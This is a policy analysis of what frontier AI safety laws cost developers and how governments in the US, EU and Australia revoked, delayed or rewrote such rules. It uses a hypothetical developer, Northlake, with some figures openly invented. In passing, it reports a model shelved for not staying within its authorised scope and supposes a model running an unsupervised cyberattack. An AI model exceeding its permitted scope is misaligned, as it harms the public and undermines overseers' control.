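Still, repeated reviews would not keep shrinking an American lead. If a laboratory releases a model every three months and each one waits 30 days for review, every model arrives 30 days late. The delay grows from one model to the next only if the laboratory stops work on the next model during the review, or if lost sales leave it short of money. The laboratory and the government also have the new model during the review, so the wait harms exports more than research.

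### Releases that developers held back themselves

Developers' own decisions in 2026 suggest that a delay need not be ruinous. In April, according to The Information, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected partners after finding that it was unusually good at discovering security flaws. About two months later, it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public. That wait was twice as long as the window in the June order, and rivals were free to launch in the meantime. A funding round completed by mid-June still valued Anthropic at $965 billion, though investors might have paid even more after a full release in April.

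OpenAI wrote in its June blog post announcing the limited preview of GPT-5.6 that it did not want this kind of government access process to become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026). In September, it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had lobbied against the May draft of the order. By September he was citing Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

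These cases are also evidence against the claim that companies will wait only if a rule makes their rivals wait too. But they are a biased sample, because the public rarely learns about a launch that a company rushed to beat a competitor. The developers in these cases already had a specific reason for concern about their models, so waiting probably avoided a large expected harm. A routine 30-day window would also hold back models with nothing wrong with them, and no company in these cases volunteered for that kind of delay.

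## The total burden, who carries it and how it could be reduced

Only some of what Northlake spends on tests, its audit and reports comes from the law. The table adds up that part for a year with four releases, once the Illinois audit has begun. The amounts for the write-up, the audit and the outside testers come from Northlake's budgets for testing and auditing. The hours of other paperwork and the regulators' fees are invented.

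| Cost that comes from the law | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Public write-up of test results | $0.32 million | $0.32 million |
| Illinois compliance audit | $0.30 million | $1.35 million |
| Internal-use summaries, disclosure statements and incident procedures (1,000 to 3,000 staff hours) | $0.25 million | $0.75 million |
| Fees for the New York and Illinois regulators | $0.20 million | $0.60 million |
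| Outside testers under the EU's Code of Practice | – | $1.20 million |
| Total | $1.07 million | $4.22 million |

The total is between 0.03% and 0.11% of Northlake's $4 billion in revenue. The low figure assumes that Northlake already hires outside testers. Neither figure includes the cost of building safeguards or delaying releases. A compulsory 30-day wait before each of the four releases would cost another $19.6 million, more than four times the high total, but no law in force requires one.

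### What others have estimated

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put the cost of complying with a draft of the AI Act at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The Future Society is a non-profit that works on AI governance. It priced three things for models trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 operations:

- internal evaluations by five extra full-time staff, on San Francisco salaries, for three months at the smallest size and 5.33 months at the largest (€362,500 to €644,042);
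- external evaluations, including a second one in case the model fails the first (€101,162 to €410,201);
- technical documentation and a quality management system (€360,000 at every size).

Compliance costs total €0.82 million for the smallest model and €1.41 million for the largest. They are a smaller percentage of investment for larger models because a model that takes 100 times as much computing needs about 33 times the investment but only 1.7 times the compliance spending.

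The percentages also depend on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the full price of the chips and other hardware, which accounts for €1.94 billion of the €1.99 billion investment in the largest model. A developer normally uses its hardware for more than one model. If that price were split equally among four models, the compliance cost for the largest would be 0.26% of investment instead of 0.07%, which is still small.

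The Future Society's total estimate of €1.41 million for the largest model may be too low for a developer that tests thoroughly. The laboratory trial in which novices tried to imitate making a virus cost $1.9 million alone. But the estimate covers only work beyond what developers already did, and few would run such a trial for every release. The Future Society called its calculations back-of-the-envelope and used the result to argue for stricter rules than those EU negotiators were then discussing.

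The US Commerce Department estimated the cost of a much narrower duty, a quarterly survey that its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in September 2024. The survey would have covered anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations or running a very large computing cluster. Companies would have told BIS their plans for the next six months, then had 30 days to answer its questions about security, ownership of the model's weights and safety test results. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the survey before BIS had finished the rule.

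In the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), BIS estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year across all companies and put the number of companies at "between zero and 15". It gave no dollar cost and did not explain how it arrived at the 5,000 hours. An agency that wants a rule has some reason to understate its burden. If 15 companies had to answer, each would spend 333 hours, or about $83,000 at Northlake's staff rate of $250 an hour. With only five companies, each would spend 1,000 hours, or $250,000.

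Industry groups including TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members could have faced the survey, replied that 5,000 hours was far too low, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, AEI, 2025). The chief executive of Pundi X, which makes cryptocurrency payment technology for shops, gave a trade publication an estimated cost of $570,000 to $815,500 per company per year, or 2,280 to 3,262 hours at $250 an hour.

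Rinehart then asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours for the first year of the BIS survey. ChatGPT answered 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. He did the same for two California privacy rules that apply to thousands of ordinary businesses, and concluded that official figures may be systematically too low. The BIS answers hardly support that conclusion, since two of the three are within about 16% of the official figure, and Claude's is close to the 1,000 hours per company implied by spreading the official total over five companies. Chatbots also have no record of what companies spend, so their agreement with an official estimate would prove little. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check.

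His ten-year totals for the privacy rules seem to contain an arithmetic error. For the rule on risk assessments, he gives $4 billion to $7 billion, discounted at 2% a year. He starts from official figures of $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. These come to between $0.45 billion and $0.70 billion over ten years, about a tenth of his total.

In its fiscal analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) counted costs to the state but not to developers. It reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight new posts, and that the department said it couldn't absorb the cost. The department's incentive is the opposite of BIS's, since a high estimate may bring it a bigger budget.

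The committee analysed a version of the bill that sent incident reports to the Department of Justice and required yearly audits from 2030. The final version dropped the audits and sent the reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the California Senate Rules Committee (2025) still repeated the old figures in its analysis of the final text. It also quoted the bill's sponsors, who argued that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The sponsors had an interest in saying so and gave no estimate in hours or dollars, but Northlake's budget supports their claim about testing.

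### Whether forecasts run high or low

Forecasts of compliance costs have been both too low and too high. According to Rinehart, the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates in 2018 and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Two extreme cases can't establish which error is more common, but they show that agencies' internal checks missed very large mistakes.

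Nobody can check the frontier AI cost forecasts against actual spending, because each forecast was for a text that never took effect in that form. The Future Society estimated the cost of the European Parliament's draft, BIS of an unfinished rule, and California's officials of a bill with an audit clause that legislators later removed.

Forecasters can underestimate costs by pricing everyone's time at employees' wages. California's economists used $56.40 an hour for privacy risk assessments, while Rinehart found a market rate of $148 for cybersecurity consultants. Forecasters can also overestimate costs by counting work that companies already do, or by including an expensive clause that is later dropped in negotiations. For frontier AI, a range like Northlake's reflects this uncertainty better than a single figure, and the evidence doesn't show that official estimates are always too low.

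### Why the same bill weighs more on a smaller company

A virus test costs about the same whether the model has a million customers or a billion. Suppose a full programme of testing, auditing and reporting costs $10 million a year, which is close to what Northlake spends.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | $10 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A company at the states' revenue threshold | $500 million | 2% |
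| Northlake | $4 billion | 0.25% |
| A much larger rival | $47 billion | 0.02% |

The largest company could recover the cost by charging two cents more per $100 of sales. The smallest would need to charge $2 more, but its customers could then switch to the larger company, so its investors would probably have to bear much of the cost.

A smaller company could spend less than the $10 million. It may release one model a year instead of four, which would cut Northlake's testing budget from $9.72 million to $5.55 million. It can also make fewer promises in its safety framework and so pay less for its audit. The state laws require only part of the spending. If the required part were $2 million, it would take 0.4% of the smallest company's revenue.

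Revenue can also be a misleading measure of what a young laboratory can afford. If a laboratory earns $20 million a year and spends $500 million on AI, the $10 million cost of testing is half of its revenue but only 2% of its spending. Investors who are willing to fund the other 98% are unlikely to leave because of that cost, although they might if the company had to wait months for an assessor.

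### The jump at a threshold

A frontier developer with $499 million in revenue has only basic reporting duties. If its revenue reaches $501 million, the following year it must also have a safety framework, produce regular risk summaries and, in Illinois, undergo an audit.

Suppose these heavier duties cost $2 million a year and half of any extra revenue is profit. The company must then sell another $4 million to offset the cost of crossing the threshold. A laboratory whose revenue doubles every year adds that much in about three days, so the duties give it little reason to stay small. A company that grows slowly might stay near the threshold for longer. A company could also avoid the duties by not training a frontier model, but such models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so another $2 million is unlikely to change its decision.

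The top tier of the FRONTIER Act could cause a bigger problem, a shortage of inspection appointments. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by amuse, compares the bill to a rule that every bridge needs an inspection when only three firms qualify to inspect and each appointment takes nine months. A company that had just entered the top tier could then afford the fee but might not get an appointment, while the established companies would already have theirs.

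The computing threshold will also cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites Epoch AI's count of three models trained with more than 10^26 operations in May 2026. That count is probably too low, because many developers keep their training figures private. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The $500 million revenue floor would exempt most small newcomers from the heavier duties, but not from the basic ones.

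### Open-weight developers

An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The technology think tank ITIF argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that the quarterly survey could burden open-source projects disproportionately, because they don't fit traditional ideas of ownership and possession. BIS wanted to know who owned and possessed a model's weights. Northlake could answer easily, but a project with contributors in 20 countries and thousands of downloaded copies would struggle.

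Publishing weights also changes the cost of testing. Northlake can put a filter between its users and a dangerous model, and can improve the filter after release. Users of an open-weight model can remove the filter, so testing the filter is of little use. The developer has to find out what the model can do without a filter, and what it can do after someone has retrained it for a harmful purpose. The developer also has to assess these risks correctly before release, because it can't recall the copies.

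Reporting may be cheaper for open-weight developers, because they can't see most of what people do with their models and so will learn of fewer incidents. But the regulator then gets less information from them.

ITIF's complaint is stronger against the BIS proposal, which had no revenue floor, than against the state laws. Under the state laws, a project that gives its model away and has little revenue would have to produce only a basic release report and incident reports. An open-weight developer that belongs to a large company doesn't get this relief, because all of the group's revenue counts.

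ITIF also proposed replacing the computing threshold with one based on performance. This might identify dangerous models better, but it would move some of the cost to companies the law isn't meant to cover, because they would have to test their models to find out whether the law applies. With a computing threshold, they can work that out from their own records of how much computing they used.

### Who pays the regulator

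California's general fund would cover the Department of Justice costs that the state's analysts forecast, so taxpayers would bear them. New York instead charges large frontier developers a pro rata assessment towards the regulator's cost of administering the disclosure duty, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Illinois has a similar charge.

If a regulator spent $2 million a year, as California's Department of Justice expected to, and ten developers split the cost equally, each would pay $200,000. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.0004% for one earning $47 billion. If they split it in proportion to revenue, the smaller company would pay about $1 for every $94 the larger one paid. The choice of formula matters far more to the smaller company than to the larger one.

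Charging developers for supervision is fairer to taxpayers, who would otherwise pay to supervise a handful of wealthy companies. But those companies then pay for every new post at the regulator, which gives them a reason to lobby against new posts.

### Which documents a developer can reuse

The California, New York and Illinois laws overlap so much that a developer can write most documents once. California and New York require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Crowell & Moring advise clients to build one programme for all three states, and say that in Illinois a developer can put the required release information in the system card it already publishes. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI calls this convergence "reverse federalism", because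 the states are setting a national standard before Congress does.

| Document | What a developer can reuse | What needs separate work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | One text for the three states, and much of it for the EU | EU: wider risks, such as large-scale manipulation |
| Release report | One public report, or part of a system card | EU: a model report for the AI Office |
| Incident report | One investigation and one account of the facts | A filing with each authority, under its own definitions and deadlines |
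| Disclosure statement | Contact and ownership details | Every two years in New York, every year in Illinois |
| Compliance audit | Evidence that the company collects for it | Only Illinois requires the audit itself |
| Stored records | One archive | Different periods: generally a model's life plus five years in the US, ten years in the EU |

The differences between American and European rules are more expensive because they can require new tests. Northlake can use its virus test for both, but the EU's Code of Practice also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Northlake therefore needs evidence about how well its model can mislead many people at once, which no American state asks for. The EU's computing threshold is also one-tenth of the American states' threshold. CSIS, again using Epoch AI's estimates, counts around 15 models between the two thresholds. Developers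 have European duties for these models but none under the three state laws.

Deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. Suppose Northlake's model carries out an unsupervised cyberattack that shuts down a power grid and kills a hospital patient. Under the Code, Northlake would have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. New York and Illinois would require a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days, or sooner if somebody was still in imminent danger. The European deadline for the power grid is shorter than the American ones, although CSIS concludes that developers generally get longer to report in Europe.

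Crowell & Moring advises designing the whole process around the strictest deadline. Northlake would then run one on-call rota covering every jurisdiction. It would sometimes rush a report that it could have sent a week later, but that costs less than running several procedures. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to do the same with the rules as a whole, following the strictest common standard everywhere. This reduces duplicated work, but one strict state can then set compliance costs for the entire country.

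### Sharing the tests

Northlake would save the most by sharing the expensive yearly work with other developers. Building tasks, timing professionals and running the laboratory trial cost the company $4.04 million a year. If five developers used the same tasks and joined the same trial, each would pay about $0.81 million, and Northlake's testing budget would fall by a third, from $9.72 million to $6.49 million.

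The industry has already tried sharing a test once. In the Boston laboratory trial, volunteers had access to models from three competing developers, and an industry body helped pay for it. A public test centre could extend the same saving to companies outside such a body. California's SB 53 creates a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, partly for safety testing. State officials estimated that the planning alone would cost $2.5 million and could not say how much the cluster would cost to run.

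A serious weakness of shared tests is that all the developers who use them have the same blind spots. If the common virology questions miss a dangerous skill, all five developers will miss it. The questions are also more likely to leak into training data when five companies hold them. Developers could sensibly share the basic tests and each write some of their own, though this would save less. A trial that runs on a fixed calendar may also not match a developer's release dates.

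### Accepting someone else's paperwork

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains how a developer would use the state-law clauses that let federal rules satisfy some state duties. A state agency first designates a federal rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The developer then files a declaration that it will follow the federal rule. If the developer later breaks that rule, it also violates state law.

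California and New York let a company meet state requirements by complying with a comparable federal law, but only for incident reports. Illinois also allows this for safety frameworks and audits. At present these clauses save almost nothing, because Congress hasn't passed a comparable law. If it does, Northlake could prepare one set of documents but would still answer to both federal and state enforcers. State agencies also have wide discretion over what counts as equivalent, so a company can't plan on the saving until an agency has designated the federal law.

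Governments could apply the same principle to audits through mutual recognition, in which each accepts audits done for the others. Michigan, for example, has a bill that would require outside audits. Suppose it passed and Michigan wanted its own thorough audit of Northlake, which would cost another $1.35 million. If Michigan instead accepted the Illinois report and asked only for extra checks costing a fifth as much, Northlake would pay $270,000 and save $1.08 million. This would also free up auditors' time while auditors are scarce.

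Recognition of another state's audits works only if the audits are similarly thorough, and Illinois sets no minimum. If Michigan had to accept the least thorough report that Illinois allows, developers would buy that one. A common standard for evidence and assurance would have to come first.

America and Europe are further from recognizing each other's assessments. The GW Regulatory Studies Center points out that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would make independent assessment compulsory, while the EU's general approach relies on a manufacturer's own declaration of compliance. The center adds that the comparison is imperfect, because the EU has separate rules for general-purpose models. Companies that sign the Code of Practice normally bring in outside evaluators, and Northlake could probably give their test results to an American assessor. But those evaluators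 wouldn't have checked whether Northlake followed its framework, so their work couldn't replace the Illinois audit.

### Tiers and clearer wording

Size tiers protect small companies from fixed costs, but under a single cut-off, a company that grows just past it faces those costs in full. Legislators could instead phase the duties in as revenue grows. A developer with between $500 million and $2 billion in revenue might need an audit only every third year, for example. This would lower the average cost of a thorough audit from $1.35 million to $450,000 a year. However, revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's model is. A small laboratory with a frontier model would go two years out of three without an outside check, and it may have fewer safety staff than a large one.

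Clearer wording can lower costs without exempting anyone. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that the text would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company facing a vague duty has to pay lawyers to guess what will satisfy the regulator, and may do unnecessary work to be safe. New York responded by bringing its text close to California's before the law took effect. This was probably the least expensive way to cut costs so far, but the law also lost substance. CSIS notes that the original bill required third-party evaluation and protected whistleblowers, and that the final one does neither.

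### One national standard

A single federal law would save less on paperwork than its supporters sometimes suggest, because the three state laws are similar. If a safety framework takes 1,000 staff hours to write and another 100 to adapt for each additional state, a company that reuses its text needs 1,200 hours to cover all three states, compared with 3,000 for three separate frameworks. Replacing the state laws with one federal law would save the 200 hours spent adapting the framework, or $50,000. Northlake would still have to adapt it for Europe.

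The stronger argument for a federal law is that it could prevent future state laws from each defining covered developers differently. Ten states with ten definitions would be a real burden. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) counts more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures this year, though most have nothing to do with frontier models. The Michigan bill already uses different thresholds from the three states that have passed laws. According to CSIS, it would apply to a developer that spends more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on computing for all its models in a year. It could therefore cover a developer that the other three laws don't.

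How much of the burden a federal law would prevent depends on which state laws it displaced, and that is the most contested part of every federal proposal. The Great American AI Act would have overridden certain state laws on AI development for three years but left much of the existing state law in place.

A national standard can also cost more than the laws it replaces. The FRONTIER Act would spare Northlake some duplicated paperwork. But Northlake earned $7 billion and spent $12 billion on AI over three years, so it exceeds both limits for the bill's top tier ($5 billion and $10 billion). It would therefore also have to pay for continuous adequacy assessment. If that cost as much as the deepest audits researchers have priced, Northlake would pay several million dollars a year more than it does under the state laws. A company with large sales but little AI spending would save money, because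 it would drop from the states' upper tier to the bill's lowest.

AEI is sceptical of heavy regulation but supports mandatory transparency, the part of the state laws that costs developers least. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If Congress wanted only to reduce developers' costs, it could copy California's law and add nothing else. But that would lose the Illinois audit, which begins in 2028 and is the only duty any state has enacted that will make a developer pay an outsider to check its claims.

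## How later governments have weakened, delayed or replaced such rules

Illinois will not require any developer to pay for an audit until January 2028, and several AI rules have not lasted that long. Since 2024, governments in the United States, Europe and Australia have revoked, vetoed, rewritten or postponed them, usually before companies had to comply in full. Often the government had not changed, and the politicians who weakened a rule had proposed or signed it a year or two earlier.

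Some of these rules covered everyday uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, rather than frontier models. But the methods politicians used to change them would also work on a frontier AI law.

### Revoking an executive order

An executive order is the easiest rule to undo, because a new president can revoke it with a signature. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, an old statute that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

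The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent companies a one-time compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, less than three months after the order. BIS needed a formal rule to make the duty permanent, and it proposed one in the Federal Register that September. The rule would have required companies to report what their tests showed about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. Even a company that stopped training large models would have had to confirm this every quarter for almost two years.

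The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment on the proposed rule. BIS then had 101 days to finish it before the next president took office, but didn't.

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revokes it in a list of 78 actions, including orders on Covid-19 vaccination for federal workers and sanctions in the West Bank, and gives no reason specific to AI. Trump gave a reason three days later, when he signed another order on AI. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), Biden's order had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle private innovation.

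Two parts of the scheme survived. Trump's order did not affect the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order a new survey without asking Congress. California, New York and Illinois also use the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 computing operations, as does the FRONTIER Act.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped another of the Biden administration's rules before formally repealing it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted exports of AI chips to most of the world, and companies had to comply from 15 May. Just before that date, BIS told its officers not to enforce the rule and said it would publish the formal rescission later. It said the rule's requirements were burdensome and that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries.

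That was an export control, not a safety test, but a state could treat its frontier law the same way. In California, New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. A new attorney general who disliked the law could decline to bring cases, even if the legislature left the law unchanged.

### Changing what an agency does

The US AI Safety Institute was also easy to change because no statute had established it. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023 to test advanced models by agreement with their developers. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). His reason, as quoted by CIO Dive, was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national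 security".

At first, CAISI's work changed less than its name. It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial models. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. But a flat budget covers less of the testing needed when developers release more models and each one is harder to test.

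The bigger changes came in 2026 and affected who ran CAISI and what it could publish. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* lists them. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. In May, the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

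MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns lost his job as CAISI director because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. By November, CAISI's staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

CAISI went on testing models throughout, but the public can no longer read the results, and officials seem to pay them little attention. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it offline, according to Transformer, but the tests appear to have had little influence on the decision. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports on their newest models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times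 its staff, which explains at least part of the difference.

A House committee unanimously approved a bill, H.R. 9363, that would write CAISI into law and provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet say what CAISI would have to do. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the committee that CAISI could certainly use more resources. A statute would stop a future secretary from abolishing CAISI simply by announcing it. But it would not prevent most of what happened in 2026 unless it also protected the director and the right to publish.

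### A veto and a narrower law in California

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first frontier bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024, about a month after the legislature passed it. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have:

- barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- made them able to shut a model down completely;
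- required a yearly outside audit from 2026.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they would be used in risky settings. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also worried that it could curtail innovation.

After vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It kept SB 1047's written safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protections and proposed public computing cluster. It left out the release ban and the shutdown requirement, and legislators removed an audit clause from SB 53 before the final vote.

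The change doesn't match the reason Newsom gave in his veto message very well. SB 53 still selects models by the computing power used to train them, and it adds a revenue test for the heavier duties, so it also misses small but dangerous models. It instead relaxed the duties that companies had lobbied against. Newsom may have been sincere about the threshold and found no better one.

The audit may yet return, because the compulsory outside verification that Newsom's experts recommended in November 2026 goes further than the clause he vetoed.

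### Rewriting a law before it takes effect

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendment in March 2026. New York governors often use the threat of a veto to get such changes.

| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Barred if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
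| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Harm to people that counts | 100 killed or seriously injured | More than 50 |
| Start | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

The changes cut the fines by 90 percent and removed the duty to hire an outside evaluator, but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. They also extended the law to smaller disasters by lowering the casualty threshold.

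Hochul complained that the duties were too vague, and copying California's wording did make them clearer. But her complaint doesn't explain why the fines had to fall, because cutting a fine from $10 million to $1 million doesn't make a duty any clearer. New York's retreat on audits did not stop Illinois from enacting its own audit duty a little over three months after Hochul signed the amendment.

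Colorado took longer to revise its law and kept less of it. Its AI Act of May 2024 covered discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The act would have required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and would have required the businesses to assess each system's effects. Governor Jared Polis signed it but warned that it created a complex compliance regime and might harm the industry. He asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

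Colorado legislators could not agree on how to change the state's AI act, so in August 2025 they moved its start to 30 June 2026, which gave opponents another legislative session. By mid-May 2026 they had replaced the act, two years after passing it and before any company had to comply with it. A headline linked from Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) calls the replacement a "notice-only framework".

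### Postponing the start in Europe

The European Union's AI Act imposes a separate set of duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or control medical devices. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

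The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, so the change took about eight months. It did so mainly because European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. The Commission also wanted to cut administrative costs, and it estimated savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 from its whole digital package, which included changes to data and privacy rules.

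The Omnibus delayed the AI Act's rules for hospitals and employers, but it did not change the main duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission gained its power to enforce those duties on 2 August, as planned. The Omnibus also added prohibitions, starting in December 2026, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

A postponement six days before a deadline puts companies that prepared early at a disadvantage. Suppose two firms each needed €1 million to prepare for the high-risk duties, and one spent it in the spring while the other bet on a delay. The second firm kept its money for another 16 months and could wait for the finished standards before deciding what to buy. The first firm then has a good reason to wait next time. The same could happen in Illinois if large developers expect the legislature to postpone the audit in late 2027.

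### Overriding the states

Congress can override, or "preempt", state law by passing a statute, but a president can't do so by executive order alone. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. An attempt to add similar language to the yearly defence bill also failed.

In December 2025, Trump signed an order to protect AI companies from what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to list state laws that conflict with national policy, and to withhold part of a federal broadband grant from the states that have them.

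The order did not stop the states from passing frontier laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, though in its weaker form, and Illinois enacted a stricter law the following July. California's law, which predates the order, is still in force.

The Justice Department joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought to block Colorado's discrimination law (Pillsbury, 2026). Colorado's legislature then repealed the law, which the governor had wanted to change from the start, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuit contributed. The case is also weak evidence of how a court would treat a frontier law, because the Colorado act regulated decisions about individual people, while the frontier laws mostly require companies to publish and report information.

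In Congress, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the Great American AI Act in a discussion draft dated 4 June 2026. It would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI models, but left states free to regulate how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have faced outside audits twice a year. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Northlake would have answered to fewer authorities but faced more frequent audits than under Illinois law.

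The block on state laws would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The time limit was meant to reassure the states, but it would also have made the rules harder to predict, because a company could not have known in 2027 whether state duties would return in 2030.

Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists two large technology trade groups among the draft's supporters and the main trade union federation among the critics of its preemption clause. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The sponsors split it into separate bills because a single bill might have had to go through as many as eight committees. The safety part became the FRONTIER Act, whose stated aim is to set uniform national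 standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, none of the bills had reached the House floor.

### Australia's two reversals

Governments also tighten rules they have loosened, and Australia has changed direction twice under the same prime minister. In September 2024, Anthony Albanese's government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing before release and checks that developers had complied. In August 2025, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended against them. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) reports that the commission preferred existing laws that don't single out AI, to avoid discouraging innovation. The government moved to a lighter approach based on voluntary guidance.

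On 15 July 2026, Albanese announced binding Australian Standards for AI, with legislation expected in early 2027. White & Case calls this a reversal, which fairly describes the government's attitude, but the content of the planned rules has changed. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, promises rules on the electricity and water that data centres use and on training AI with the work of Australian artists. It discusses safety more briefly, mentioning a new AI Safety Institute and consumer safety priorities that the government would publish later.

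Those priorities came five days later and include a legal duty of care that would require AI companies to design their services to prevent foreseeable harm. Lander & Rogers' *Australian AI regulation* describes the new plans as more targeted than the 2024 guardrails and warns that the direction "may evolve before implementation". A company that had built a testing programme for the 2024 proposal still could not know whether the new law would require it. It also had no data centre rules to prepare for until 2026.

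### The American midterms of November 2026

The midterm elections on 3 November made tighter federal rules more likely. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to 173 and took the Senate 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They take control of both houses in January 2027.

Trahan has already begun to rewrite the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would add duties to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would also require developers to report more kinds of safety incidents. Obernolte, who sponsored the original bill, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

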